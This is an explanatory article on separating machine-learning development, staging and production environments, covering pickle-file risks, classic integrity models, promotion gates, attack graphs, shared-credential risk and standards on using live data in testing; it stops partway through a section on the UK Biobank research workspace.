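# Separating machine-learning development, staging and production, and choosing between avoiding a risk and containing it

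## The stages of a machine-learning pipeline and the risks between them

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes more from data than from hand-written rules. Engineers choose an algorithm, run it over many examples and keep the resulting numbers, called weights. Getting a model into use takes a series of steps known as a pipeline, and running those steps in an orderly, partly automated way is called MLOps, short for machine-learning operations. Most organisations that do this beyond a small scale keep research, testing and live service on separate machines with separate accounts. The separation is partly for reliability and partly for security, so that an intruder who takes over a researcher's laptop does not also gain control of the service that customers use.

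Research also depends on tools and file formats that would be dangerous in a live service. One example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file contains instructions that can call code when a program loads it. An organisation can forbid pickle everywhere, or let researchers keep using it and try to stop pickle files from reaching anything important.

### One model, from data to monitoring

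When a mail provider builds a model to recognise spam, the project goes through much the same phases as any other machine-learning project, though people divide them differently. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has five phases, from design to end of life. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in August 2025, has nine. The AI red team at the chip maker NVIDIA, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses before others do, has a plainer list. Published by Will Pearce and Joseph Lucas in June 2023, it runs from ideation through data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring to the system's shutdown.

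The early phases take place in the development environment, which consists of the machines, accounts and data that researchers use to experiment and train models. The mail provider collects messages from public archives and its own users. Data engineers remove duplicates and errors and convert the messages to one format. A training run turns the messages into weights, and an evaluation run tests the weights on messages not used in training. Researchers repeat this cycle many times, so they need to be free to create tables, try out libraries and delete what they no longer need. Databricks, which sells a platform for this kind of work, therefore gives data scientists read and write access to its development data.

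The staging environment comes next. It is a copy of the live system in which engineers test a release before users depend on it. In the Databricks workflow, they first test individual pieces of code and then run all the pipelines together, from data preparation through training to monitoring. Databricks recommends that staging match production as closely as is reasonable, but it allows shorter training runs. If the spam filter takes a lot of compute to train, the staging run can use a small subset of the mail or stop after fewer iterations. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on such pipelines, describes a process in which a model goes live only after automated performance checks and a manual review.

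Deployment puts the filter into the production environment, the live system that serves users or drives decisions. Databricks calls the new version the "Challenger" and the version in service the "Champion", and the Challenger replaces the Champion if it does better in a comparison. Monitoring in production tracks whether incoming mail has drifted from the training data and whether accuracy is falling. If either check shows a problem, the team goes back to retraining or to development. Access narrows as the filter moves toward production, where data scientists typically cannot write or run jobs, although Databricks recommends letting them read production logs and test results.

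### What an attacker can reach

A security boundary is a line that data, files, credentials or network traffic may cross only through an enforced check. If researchers and the live mail service can both write to the same storage folder, there is no boundary between them at that point, even if they use different machines. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), written for the US standards institute NIST, gives high priority to separating and protecting every environment involved in development. It is less strict about the method, saying to consider isolating the environments from each other "to the extent feasible".

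The attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can put something into a system or take something out. A spam filter has a wide attack surface because outsiders write both its training data and the messages that the finished model reads. OpenSSF gives example attacks for each stage of a pipeline. These are illustrations rather than a record of incidents, but they show how many openings there are apart from the model itself.

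| Phase | Usual environment | An attack that OpenSSF describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection and processing | Development | Forged records in a spam dataset teach the model to pass malicious mail as safe |
| Training | Development | An altered plotting library copies training data out while a researcher uses it |
| Evaluation | Development and staging | Poisoned test data lets an inaccurate model pass its tests |
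| Deployment | Between staging and production | An intruder swaps the approved model package for an altered one |
| Serving | Production | Repeated queries let an outsider build a copy of the model |
| Monitoring | Production | Odd but harmless inputs set off so many alarms that staff stop reading them |

Blast radius is everything an attacker can reach after compromising one component. Suppose a researcher at the mail provider downloads a model from a public site, and the file contains hostile code that runs with the researcher's access rights. If those rights cover only a few experimental tables, the damage may be limited to that person's work. If the researcher's password also gives access to the store of approved models, the attacker can change what production loads, and the blast radius includes every mailbox.

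Pearce and Lucas, of NVIDIA's red team, think a compromise at any stage is likely to affect stages both upstream and downstream, because each stage depends on the one before it and the tools are closely tied together. They recommend privilege tiering, which gives each stage its own accounts and rights so that a credential from one stage does not work in another. They claim only that this "potentially" keeps an incident from spanning a whole pipeline.

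*Towards Secure MLOps* offers some support for their worry. It cites research by IBM's X-Force team on widely used platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google Cloud Vertex AI, which found that an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data, steal models and exploit production pipelines. The survey also describes how a misconfiguration at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, exposed credentials that opened its private code repositories. Both accounts show that a single working login can be enough to give an attacker this kind of access, but the survey reports them second-hand, and neither establishes how often such incidents happen.

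An organisation that has found a risk of this kind can avoid it or mitigate it. Avoidance means not using the component that causes the risk. If the mail provider bans pickle, no pickle file can hurt it, but researchers have to give up or rework whatever depended on the format. A mitigating control makes the harm less likely or less severe while the component stays in use. For example, the provider might allow pickle only on machines that hold no customer mail and have no route to production.

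Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place. Here, a hostile file could still wreck a research machine and the experiments on it. Booth and colleagues ask organisations to document the parts of a model that their secure practices do not cover. This records some of the residual risk, so that someone knows what the organisation has accepted.

### Where machine learning strains the separation

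In ordinary software, development, staging and production are fairly easy to keep separate. Databricks (2022) describes production as running only production code and producing only production data, and says that models disrupt this correspondence. ETSI likewise lists differences in data management among the reasons AI needs its own security requirements. Three difficulties matter most when choosing between banning a component and containing it.

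Machine-learning development often needs real data, whereas a web developer can usually test a form with invented names. A researcher who wants to know why the spam filter misses a new kind of fraud needs the messages it missed, which are in production. Databricks therefore recommends that data scientists have read-only access to production data from the development workspace, or a copied snapshot if that isn't possible. Microsoft also gives them read-only access in its reference design for machine learning on Databricks, and adds that the development environment can hold mirrored data with confidential parts redacted.

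Read-only access stops an intruder with a researcher's account from altering customers' mail, but not from copying it. The environment with the loosest controls can therefore give access to some of the most sensitive data in the company. Booth and colleagues seem to accept this as unavoidable, since they do not forbid production data in development and ask only that it stay in approved environments and in approved locations within them.

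The released product is a large file of weights that nobody can read. With a mail server, by contrast, a reviewer can go through the source code line by line, and a build machine can then compile the release from exactly that text. Booth and colleagues warn that some models are so complex that nobody can easily inspect them thoroughly, which could let code execute undetected. OpenSSF adds that security teams have to rely on indirect methods such as adversarial testing, and that current tools for explaining a model's decisions are poor at revealing hidden backdoors (behaviour planted by an attacker that appears only on a chosen trigger). A digital signature can prove that the file arriving in production is the one that left development, but not that the training was free of tampering.

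This difficulty is greatest when the team trains the final model in development and ships the model file to production. In most situations, Databricks recommends promoting the training code instead and training the final model in production, on the full production data. A colleague can then review the code before it is promoted. The drawback is that the team has to run the training in every environment, though staging may use only a subset of the data.

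The method also doesn't help much with weights from outside sources. In one of OpenSSF's examples, an attacker publishes an altered pre-trained model on a public hub, researchers adapt it to their own task, and the planted behaviour survives the further training. A reviewer of the training code would see an ordinary line that fetches a file.

Some model files run code when a program opens them. Security teams usually review code and set access rules for data. Booth and colleagues name the blurring of the line between code and data as a challenge peculiar to AI, and a pickle file is a clear example. It looks like a store of weights, but loading it can run whatever instructions its maker put there, before the model has classified any messages.

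Ordinary quality checks can also trigger an attack. In the Databricks workflow, for instance, the validation step loads the model before examining it. If the model is a malicious pickle file and nothing restricts the loader, its code runs during validation, before the step can reject the file.

### The compromise that NVIDIA's red team proposed

In the same June 2023 post, Pearce and Lucas described an example control from NVIDIA that lets researchers keep using pickles. The organisation blocks pickles outside development environments and requires teams to convert production models to a format less prone to code execution, such as ONNX, which is used to exchange models between software libraries. Sensitive environments therefore never load pickles. Pearce and Lucas also pointed out that torch files, which researchers save with the popular PyTorch library, contain pickles, so the rule affects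 many people who have never knowingly used the format.

Not using pickles at all would be ideal, according to the paper, but "security is often about compromises", and organisations should add mitigating controls "where the complete avoidance of issues is not practical". The mail provider would avoid the risk in production and contain it in development. That seems sensible, because the live service has the most to lose from a hostile file and the least need to load arbitrary ones, while roughly the reverse is true for researchers.

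Some risk remains even if everyone follows the rule. The machine that converts a pickle has to open it, which exposes that machine to whatever the file contains. Conversion also doesn't change what the model has learned, so a spam filter trained on forged messages will still pass malicious mail after it becomes an ONNX file. Development is no safer than before. If researchers there can read production mail, as Databricks and Microsoft both suggest, a hostile pickle may be able to read it too. Several common research tools also come without a login, according to the post, so an intruder who is already inside can get into those too.

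The statement is practitioners' advice. Pearce and Lucas work on attacks professionally, and their reasoning is easy to follow, but the post contains no count of attacks that the rule stopped, no comparison between teams that banned pickle and teams that contained it, and no estimate of how much work conversion takes. It also presents the block on pickles tentatively, as what "an example control might be". It gives no test for when avoidance stops being practical, and almost any team with a deadline could say that it has. A team that wants to follow the advice still has to answer the harder question of when a boundary is good enough to justify keeping a risky component.

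## How separating environments limits an attack

A boundary between development and production has to work in both directions. It must protect the service's integrity by keeping hostile or untested files out of production, where they could change what the service does. It must also keep customers' mail confidential by preventing it from moving into development, where more people and more experimental software could read it. The mail provider needs both protections for its spam filter, and a rule that provides one may not provide the other.

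Two formal models from the 1970s illustrate how separation limits an attack. The Bell–LaPadula model, which deals with military secrets, lets a person or program read only at or below its own secrecy level and write only at or above it. The Biba model of 1977 applies the reverse rules to trustworthiness. *Integrity Policies* (2009), a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, uses i(s) for the integrity level of a person or program s and i(o) for the level of a file o. Under Biba's strict policy, s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o) and write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

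Suppose the provider rates production high for both secrecy and integrity, and development low for both. The two models then give these results:

| Movement | Bell–LaPadula alone | Biba alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A researcher reads production mail | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A production program copies mail into development | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A researcher writes to production | Allowed | Forbidden |
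| A production program reads a file from development | Allowed | Forbidden |

Together, the models forbid all four movements. The provider could then never release a new filter, because production could not read anything a researcher had made. Any organisation that ships software needs an exception to these rules, and an attacker will look for a way to use it.

The Illinois slides also describe two looser versions of Biba's policy. Under the low-water-mark version, a program may read an untrusted file, but its own integrity level then falls to that of the file. A production server that loaded an unchecked model would lose the right to change mailboxes. Because levels never rise, eventually no program can access the high-integrity files. The ring version lets any program read any file and restricts only writing. This is reasonable if reading is harmless, but it doesn't suit pickle files, because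 a trusted server that loads a hostile pickle runs the attacker's code with the server's right to write.

### Lipner's rules for programmers

Lipner (1982), in *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications*, took the military approach into business computing. Non-discretionary controls are ones that the system enforces and users cannot waive. Lipner worked at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and the University of Illinois slides call his model the first realistic one for commercial use. They list five requirements from his paper:

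1. Users work with existing production programs and databases and do not write their own programs.
2. Programmers develop and test on a non-production system. If they need real data, they obtain it through a special process and use it on that system.
3. Installing a program from the development system on the production system also takes a special process.
4. The organisation controls and audits the installation process.
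5. Managers and auditors can see both the state of the system and its logs.

The second requirement keeps untested programs off the production system and lets real data leave it only by a controlled route. In *Integrity Policies*, a lecture from the University of Texas at Dallas, Kantarcioglu draws a principle of separation of duty from the list. If a critical job takes two or more steps, at least two different people should perform them. His example is moving an application into production.

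Lipner turned the requirements into labels, and Young's *Lipner's Model* describes them for each role. An application developer has a development label and can neither read nor change production code. An ordinary user has a production label and can run production code and change production data, but cannot change the code, because it has a higher integrity level. At the mail provider, the running filter would have the ordinary user's role. It could read the model file and mark messages as spam, but an intruder who took it over could not use it to overwrite the model.

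Only "system controllers" can move software from development to production. Young points out that this requires changing the software's labels, which neither Bell–LaPadula nor Biba has an obvious way to do, so the controllers need a special permission. The permission limits who may release a program, but the controllers still need a way to decide whether the program is safe.

Lipner's first set of labels was also too rigid. According to the Illinois slides, it prevented a developer from running a program to repair a damaged production database, and the revised labels include a separate class for repairs. The mail provider would face the same problem if the live filter began deleting genuine mail. Whoever fixed it would need access that the normal rules forbid, and an attacker who stole the repair account would get that access too.

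Labels also cannot stop someone with production rights from writing a program on the production system. According to the slides, no technical control can prevent this, and the usual remedy is to delete the software tools from that system. For the provider, this would mean keeping notebook servers and training libraries off the machines that run the live filter.

### Clark and Wilson's rule for untrusted input

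In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a rule for the check itself in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. The paper, which Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, draws on the way businesses prevent fraud and error. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, a clerk records both halves of an entry or neither.

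The paper divides data into constrained items, which the integrity rules protect, and unconstrained items, which might contain anything. Only a transformation procedure, a program that someone has certified for the purpose, may change a constrained item. Under the fifth certification rule, a procedure that accepts unconstrained input must either turn every possible value into valid constrained data or reject it. For example, a bank's program for typed deposits checks the number and either records it or rejects it without changing anything.

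Clark and Wilson thought Biba's model made it too hard to raise the integrity of data, because only a security officer or a trusted process could do it. They called this restriction "clearly unrealistic", since data entry is the most common thing a computer system does. In their own model, the officer certifies the method for raising integrity, so nobody has to approve each item.

Clark and Wilson agreed with Lipner that only certified production programs should handle data, but they objected that his labels attach to programs and data separately, so they cannot specify which programs may change a particular item. With labels alone, any program with suitable production rights could write to the provider's store of approved models. Clark and Wilson would have the system keep a list of the programs allowed to write to that store, containing only one program.

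Clark and Wilson's fourth enforcement rule separates duties by barring anyone who can certify a procedure from running it. William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's, wrote in a workshop position paper that "he who can use it cannot modify it", and that whoever can modify it cannot use it.

The weak point is certification, which the paper describes as complex and prone to error, and which someone must repeat after every change to the program. Participants at the October 1987 workshop thought "certification" was probably the wrong word for what the rules involved. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duty, yet failed the Clark–Wilson rules. Since a sound system can break the rules, they are better used as a design guide than as a pass-or-fail test.

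### Applying both to a model release

When a researcher at the mail provider finishes a new spam filter, the file counts as unconstrained data, even though a trusted colleague made it. In the Illinois slides, any new program is unconstrained data until someone has certified it. The file then goes to a promotion gate, which runs the checks a model must pass before it moves to a more trusted environment. The gate is what Lipner calls the special process for installation and what Clark and Wilson call a transformation procedure. It is the only program that can write to the production model store.

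The gate either places a valid model in the store or rejects the file and leaves the store unchanged. It might, for example, convert a pickle file to a safer format. A gate that lets a doubtful file through with a warning breaks the rule, because production would then load a file that hasn't been validated.

"Every possible value" is the hardest part of the requirement to satisfy, because a gate that handles a thousand benign models correctly may still fail on a file written to attack it. For instance, if a malicious pickle file runs code during validation, the attacker would control the one program that can write to the store. The provider has to test the gate with malformed and malicious files and give it no more access than it needs.

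Validity is also much harder to define for a model than for a bank account. In the Illinois slides, a bank account is valid if today's balance equals yesterday's balance plus deposits minus withdrawals, but there is no such equation for a spam filter. The gate can check that the file has the expected format, the weights have the right dimensions and the filter scores well on a set of test messages. A filter that passes these checks may still contain a backdoor, so the rule gives the provider good assurance about the file's form but much less about its behaviour.

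Separation of duty covers part of the gap. The researcher who trained the filter should not approve its release, and the engineer who maintains the gate should not be able to submit models to it. Clark and Wilson also require each procedure to write enough information to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct the operation. For a model release, that might be the submitter's name, a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, the version of the gate and the outcome. If the provider later discovers a bad model, it can use the log to find the other files the same account submitted.

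### The five parts of a boundary

The provider has to build the boundary between environments from several mechanisms, and sharing any one of them across environments can make the others ineffective.

| Part | When it is separate | When development and production share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network rules | Production accepts connections only from a short list of machines | Code on a research laptop can contact production services and try every weakness in them |
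| Accounts | People and programs have a different identity in each environment | One stolen login works in both |
| Secrets | Each environment has its own passwords, keys and access tokens | A key left in a research notebook opens production, even if staff accounts are separate |
| Storage | Only the gate can write to the production model store | A researcher's account can replace a model without going through the gate |
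| Administrators | A different administrator account manages each environment | One login can rewrite all the other rules |

Privilege tiering deals mainly with accounts and secrets. At the mail provider, a researcher who also helps run the live service would have two identities. The research identity could start training jobs and submit files to the gate, but would have no access to production. The production identity could restart the filter, but the researcher would never use it on the laptop that loads downloaded models. If the same password or device unlocked both identities, an attacker who got hold of it could use both, and the separation would give little protection.

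*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from the US research organisation RAND, recommends a similar arrangement for training environments and model repositories. It combines role-based access control, which assigns rights to jobs rather than individuals, with least privilege, which gives each job only the rights it needs. When someone leaves the research team, the organisation removes their role, which also removes all the rights attached to it.

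Programs need tiered access as much as people do. A nightly training job needs a credential to log in to storage, and the job's author may give it broad rights so that it never fails. Because staging copies the live system, an engineer who sets it up may also copy the live passwords. An attacker who breaks into staging, which is less closely watched, can then log in to the live system.

Storage can be vulnerable even when every account is separate. NVIDIA's red team suggests a practice scenario in which an outsider has changed files in a public storage area that holds production models. The intruder needs no stolen login to do this. In another scenario, someone scans the internal network from a server that hosts a language model. This attack starts in production and moves inward, so the network rules have to limit connections out of production as well as into it.

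Administrator access is the hardest part to separate. On Unix systems, the administrator account, root, can act as any other user. The Illinois slides conclude that nothing can separate root from the people who certify procedures without changing what root is. A cloud account with full rights over both environments creates the same problem. The provider can at least use different administrator accounts for development and production, keep the logs where neither account can erase them, and reserve the most powerful account for emergencies.

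### Tracing an attacker's route

Checking the five parts one by one can miss a route that runs through several of them. An attack graph maps such routes. Each point is something the attacker has gained, such as a key or control of a laptop, and each arrow is a step the attacker can take once they have what it requires.

For the mail provider, a small graph might start with a malicious pickle file on a public site. A researcher loads it, and the attacker's code runs on the laptop and finds an access key in a notebook folder. The attacker then replaces the filter in the production model store. This last step needs both the key and a network route to the store, so removing either one cuts the path. If a second path runs through a shared storage folder, the provider has to cut that as well. Analysts can use such a graph to see whether any path reaches production, how many steps the shortest one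 takes, and which few changes would cut them all.

Conventional attack graphs leave out much of what matters in machine learning. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to add it. The paper starts from MulVAL, an existing framework that builds attack graphs from the software on each machine, the services it runs, its file permissions and the machines it can reach over the network. MulVAL treats one writable file much like another, but someone who alters a training file can change the decisions of the model trained on it, even if the model runs on a different machine. The paper extends MulVAL to include attacks of this kind.

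They also compared research pipelines with production ones, using Uber's Michelangelo platform and Google's TensorFlow Extended as references. In a typical research pipeline, one person works on a single machine with a fixed dataset, runs each step by hand and gives the engineering team a trained model and a report, so the handoff is the one obvious point to guard. A production pipeline runs on a cluster of computers, takes in live data and frequently retrains its models automatically.

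Automatic retraining gives an attacker a route into production that bypasses development. For example, a spammer could send carefully chosen messages to the provider's users. The messages enter the production data store, the next training run learns from them, and the new filter goes into service. Even complete separation between the researchers and production would not stop this attack. Bitton and colleagues include a data validation step before retraining to detect anomalies that could teach the model something wrong, and the provider would need to treat that step as a boundary too.

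A feature store is a database of prepared inputs for models, such as the number of links in a message. It is awkward to separate by environment because teams use the same store for experiments, continuous training and the live service. They share it because a model performs worse if its live inputs differ from those it trained on. The provider could give researchers a read-only copy, which would stop them from altering live inputs but would still expose any customer information the inputs contain.

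An attack graph is only as complete as the inventory used to build it. If nobody knows about the key in the notebook folder, the graph has no arrow there, and production looks unreachable. A path on the graph also doesn't show how likely an attacker is to complete it. Bitton and colleagues added severity scores for attacks on models, derived from security experts' rankings, but these scores don't measure how often attacks happen.

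RAND's support for segmentation (dividing a network into parts with controlled connections between them) likewise rests on judgement. RAND expects segmentation to reduce unauthorised access to training environments and to limit the damage from a compromised component. It ranks its controls by how much risk they could remove, based on a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses. Segmentation comes second among the five controls for training, behind privacy measures such as anonymisation and just ahead of access control. The ranking is a sensible place to start, but it does not measure how many attacks segmentation stops.

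### The effect of one shared credential

A calculation with invented numbers shows why separating accounts and secrets matters so much. Suppose an attacker must breach three boundaries to reach the live filter, and has a probability of 0.2 of breaching each. If the breaches are independent, the probability of breaching all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

Now suppose there is also a probability of 0.05 that the attacker obtains one credential that opens all three. In general, if c is the probability of obtaining the shared credential, b the probability of breaching one boundary and n the number of boundaries, the attacker succeeds with probability

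P = c + (1 − c) × bⁿ

The first term covers cases in which the credential opens everything, and the second covers the rest, in which the attacker has to breach each boundary separately. With the numbers above, P = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, so the single credential makes a successful attack about seven times as likely.

| Design | Probability that the attacker reaches production |
| --- | --- |
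| Three boundaries, no shared credential | 0.0080 |
| Three boundaries, 0.05 chance of a credential that opens all three | 0.0576 |
| The same, with a fourth boundary that the credential also opens | 0.0515 |
| Three boundaries, with the credential risk cut to 0.025 | 0.0328 |
| Three boundaries, 0.05 chance of a credential that opens only two | 0.0176 |

Adding a fourth boundary barely helps. P cannot fall below 0.05, however many boundaries the provider adds, as long as the credential opens them all. Halving the credential risk reduces P by about four times as much as adding the fourth boundary. The provider might do this by shortening the credential's life or removing copies of it from scripts and notebooks.

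The last row represents privilege tiering. The credential is as easy to steal as before, but it no longer works at one of the boundaries, where the attacker again has only a 0.2 chance of getting through. P is therefore 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0176. In this example, stopping the credential from working at one boundary lowers P more than halving the chance that it is stolen.

Which of these options reduces the risk most depends on the values of b and c. With c below about 0.013, adding a fourth boundary would reduce the risk more than halving c would. An organisation that has already limited its shared credentials may therefore be right to spend its money on another boundary. Few organisations will know their own values of b and c. Real breaches are also seldom fully independent, because the same unpatched software or careless administrator may weaken several boundaries together. The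 shared credential in the formula can represent any such common cause.

### What standards require

The most specific US federal rule is CM-4(1), a control in NIST's catalogue SP 800-53. It requires organisations to analyse changes in a separate test environment before putting them into operation, looking for security and privacy problems caused by flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility or deliberate malice. The web page *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, from myctrl.tools, reproduces the control and its guidance on what counts as separate. Activity in the test environment must not affect operations, and operational information must not inadvertently pass into the test environment. Biba and Bell–LaPadula dealt with the same two directions of flow.

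The separation may be physical or logical. Tenable's *CM 4(1)*, which uses an older wording of the guidance, gives virtual machines as an example of logical separation and lets each organisation decide how strong the mechanism must be. A mail provider could therefore run staging and production on the same physical computers and still comply, if it could justify how strongly it had separated them.

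Whether a system must have a separate test environment depends on its impact level. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* assigns controls to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems according to the harm a failure could cause, and myctrl.tools places CM-4(1), the control that requires the separate environment, in the high baseline. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, uses the same three levels. In Cloudaware's *CM-4 Impact Analyses (L)(M)(H)*, a listing of FedRAMP's controls, the general duty to analyse changes applies at all three levels, but the separate test environment is required only at the high level. myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Impact Analyses* shows that the US Defense Department's cloud rules include the control at the high version of level 4 and at levels 5 and 6.

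A moderate-impact service can meet its baseline without a separate test environment, though it still has to analyse its changes. CM-4(1) concerns the separation of testing from operation, so a provider could satisfy it with a well-isolated staging environment while its researchers' machines remained connected to production by another route.

Some broader rules are older and simpler. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments* (2008), a standard for the US state's own computer systems, requires production to be logically or physically separated from development and testing. It also restricts developers' access to operational systems. Its stated purpose is to prevent changes that could harm integrity or availability, and does not mention data leaking into development. Control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the international standard for managing information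 security, also covers the separation of development, test and production environments.

RAND's guide is voluntary but goes further into machine learning. It places network segmentation, boundary controls, and identity and access control in all four phases of its lifecycle, from design to operation. RAND repeats these controls on the grounds that each phase needs them in a different form and that a gap in any phase can undermine the whole system. A mail provider that followed the guide would isolate the machines it uses to train the spam filter as well as the copy on which it tests the result.

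## Production data in development and staging

Isolating the machines that train and test the spam filter does little for customers' privacy if researchers copy customers' mail onto them. Researchers have good reason to want that mail, because a filter that does well on invented or reduced data may do badly in production. The mail provider can copy the mail to the researchers' machines or run their work where the mail is stored, and the choice affects what has to cross the boundary between development and production.

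### Why small or invented data can mislead

A spam filter learns the patterns in its training messages. If the provider's staff write the spam themselves, the filter may learn only what they imagine spam looks like. A sample of real mail avoids that problem but may contain too few examples of rare attacks.

Suppose a day's mail contains a million messages, 50 of which are a new kind of invoice fraud, and the filter would catch 80% of such frauds in the long run. The standard error of the measured catch rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of frauds in the test. With all 50 frauds, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. A random tenth of the mail contains about five frauds, which raises it to about 18 points. With five frauds, missing two instead of one lowers the measured catch rate from 80% to 60%. A 1% sample has about a 60% chance of containing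 none of the frauds.

The provider could keep every known fraud and discard most of the ordinary mail. This helps with frauds already labelled, but not with those nobody has noticed. The sample still consists of customers' real messages, and it is too small to test whether the pipeline will keep up with a full day's traffic.

### Staging as a store of sensitive data

Teams that lack realistic data in development tend to look for it in staging. Caldarini (2025), a machine-learning engineer at the financial-data company FactSet, describes how this happens in *The Hidden Infrastructure Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. In this account, development holds perhaps a tenth of the real transaction flow, while staging receives a substantial part of the live data. Researchers therefore run model experiments in staging, data scientists check new input features there, and two more teams use it to test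 pipelines and integration.

When four teams run experiments in staging, they compete for machines and leave behind old models and data, so test results become hard to reproduce. Staging also stops resembling production, which doesn't serve experimenters. Organisations often discover that teams depend on staging during an urgent fix, when they need the environment and cannot clear it. Caldarini presents this as a familiar pattern but gives no measurements, so the account doesn't show how common it is.

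Caldarini treats the problem as operational, but it also affects security. At the mail provider, staging would now hold a large amount of real mail, and members of four teams would have accounts there. UpGuard's *PM-25*, a guide to the NIST control on personal information in testing, training and research, lists two typical failures. One is an old copy of production data in a closed staging environment that is still accessible. The other is a database snapshot with unmasked personal details on a developer's workstation. Deleting a customer's mailbox from production would not remove that customer's data from either copy.

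Copying production data into staging also means that a breach of either environment can leak it. If production has a 1% chance of a breach in a year and staging a 5% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that the mail leaks from at least one of them is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. Even eliminating the risk in production would only reduce that to 5%.

Research storage can be weakly guarded. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the security company Wiz, describes a link that Microsoft's researchers published for downloading image-recognition models. The link opened the entire storage account, which included backups of two employees' workstations containing passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages. It first appeared in July 2020 and would have worked until 2051 if Wiz had not reported it in June 2023. Microsoft (2023) said that the account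 held no customer data and that the company had wrongly dismissed an alert about the link from its own scanner. The link also allowed anyone to overwrite files. Wiz pointed out that the models used the pickle format, so an attacker could have planted code in them that would run whenever someone loaded them.

### Rules on live data in testing

Control SA-3(2) in NIST's catalogue, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-3(2) Use Of Live Or Operational Data*, requires an organisation to approve, document and control any use of live data in preproduction environments such as development, test or integration. The organisation must also protect those environments at the same impact or classification level as the data. If the provider rates customers' mail as high-impact and copies it into staging, it must protect staging as a high-impact system.

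According to myctrl.tools' *ISM-1420*, Australia's government security manual allows production data in a development or testing environment only if that environment has the same level of security as production. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is stricter with federal tax information. It tells agencies to avoid live data in tests, use dummy data wherever possible and obtain specific authorisation for any exception.

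Control 8.33 of ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is much less specific. *ISO 27001 8.33 Test Information Requirement* quotes its full text: "Test information shall be appropriately selected, protected and managed." High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.33 Test Information* says the purpose is to keep tests relevant and protect operational information. An organisation could therefore fall short by testing on data too artificial to reveal anything, but the control lets it decide how realistic the data must be.

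Ordinary research is difficult to do under production-level controls, which don't let researchers install whatever libraries they like or open every pickle file they download. The provider would have to take away much of that freedom or keep customers' mail out of development.

### Promoting the model or the code

In the first of two common release designs, a researcher trains the filter in development on real mail and saves it as a file. Engineers test the file in staging, and production loads the file if it passes. The provider promotes the finished model, so it has to check an opaque file at the boundary.

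In the second design, which Databricks generally recommends, the provider promotes the training code after a review and trial runs. A production account then trains the live filter on the full mail archive. *Environment Splitting*, a guide from the machine-learning platform vendor Valohai, adds practical controls. Production takes code only from the repository's main branch, which nobody can change without approval. Production data is accessible from the production network but not from development machines.

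| | Promoting the model | Promoting the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data crossing the boundary | Customers' mail, or access to it, enters development | Training results return to researchers |
| Files entering production | The model, with its supporting code sent separately | Training code and supporting code |
| Access to the full training data | Researchers | A production account that runs approved code |
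| Training for one release | One full run | Trial runs in development and staging, then a full run in production |
| Debugging | Researchers can examine the model beside the messages it misjudged | Researchers work mainly from scores and logs |

The extra computation depends mostly on how much training development needs. Suppose a full run takes 1,000 machine-hours and training time rises in proportion to the data. Promoting the model requires 1,000 hours of training. If a tenth of the data is enough in development and a twentieth in staging, promoting the code takes 100 + 50 + 1,000 = 1,150 hours, or 15% more. If researchers need a full run in development before they can trust the design, the total is 2,050 hours, slightly more than double.

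Databricks' *Model deployment patterns* suggests promoting the model when training is very expensive or hard to reproduce, though it gives no cost figures. Its example of expensive training is a large network for classifying documents, which a team would seldom retrain. For a fraud detector that is retrained every week, promoting code is more convenient because the team can approve the code once and run it repeatedly. If the team promoted the model instead, a new file would arrive from development each week, and the production team may not accept a model built by an automated job there.

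Access to production data for debugging is harder to settle. Databricks insists that data scientists see the results of production training, because they know how to recognise and fix problems specific to machine learning. If those results include the messages that the filter misjudged, the logs will bring customers' mail back into development. The provider could instead return error counts by type of message and let researchers view individual messages only inside production. That would slow debugging, and some faults would take days longer to find.

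Promoting code also means running researchers' code with read access to every mailbox. A reviewer has to consider whether the code, or any library it installs, could send the mail elsewhere. Training can give slightly different weights on each run, so the provider has to evaluate the model trained in production, regardless of how the earlier one scored. Valohai's example includes this evaluation before deployment.

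Databricks also describes a hybrid, in which the team promotes the code to staging, trains there on the full production data and then promotes the model to production. This saves training costs in production but adds operating costs in staging. For the mail provider, the hybrid would put the whole archive in staging and still send a model file across the boundary, so it seems a poor choice unless staging already has production-level protection. The provider retrains often and holds very private data, which favours promoting the code to production instead.

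### Read-only access and the UK Biobank exposure

Researchers still need to look at real mail while they decide what to build. One way to allow this is to give them a controlled workspace, a set of machines where they can read and analyse the data but cannot alter the originals. They may remove only their results, but whether they can also copy the mail out depends on how the workspace checks what leaves.

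UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on about 500,000 British volunteers, ran such a workspace without an adequate check. From 2012, approved researchers could download data with names and other direct identifiers removed. The charity opened a cloud workspace in 2021 and made it the default for nearly all research in 2024. By the end of August 2024, its platform provider had marked the charity's data files in thousands of existing projects as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download their own results, which they needed for publication.

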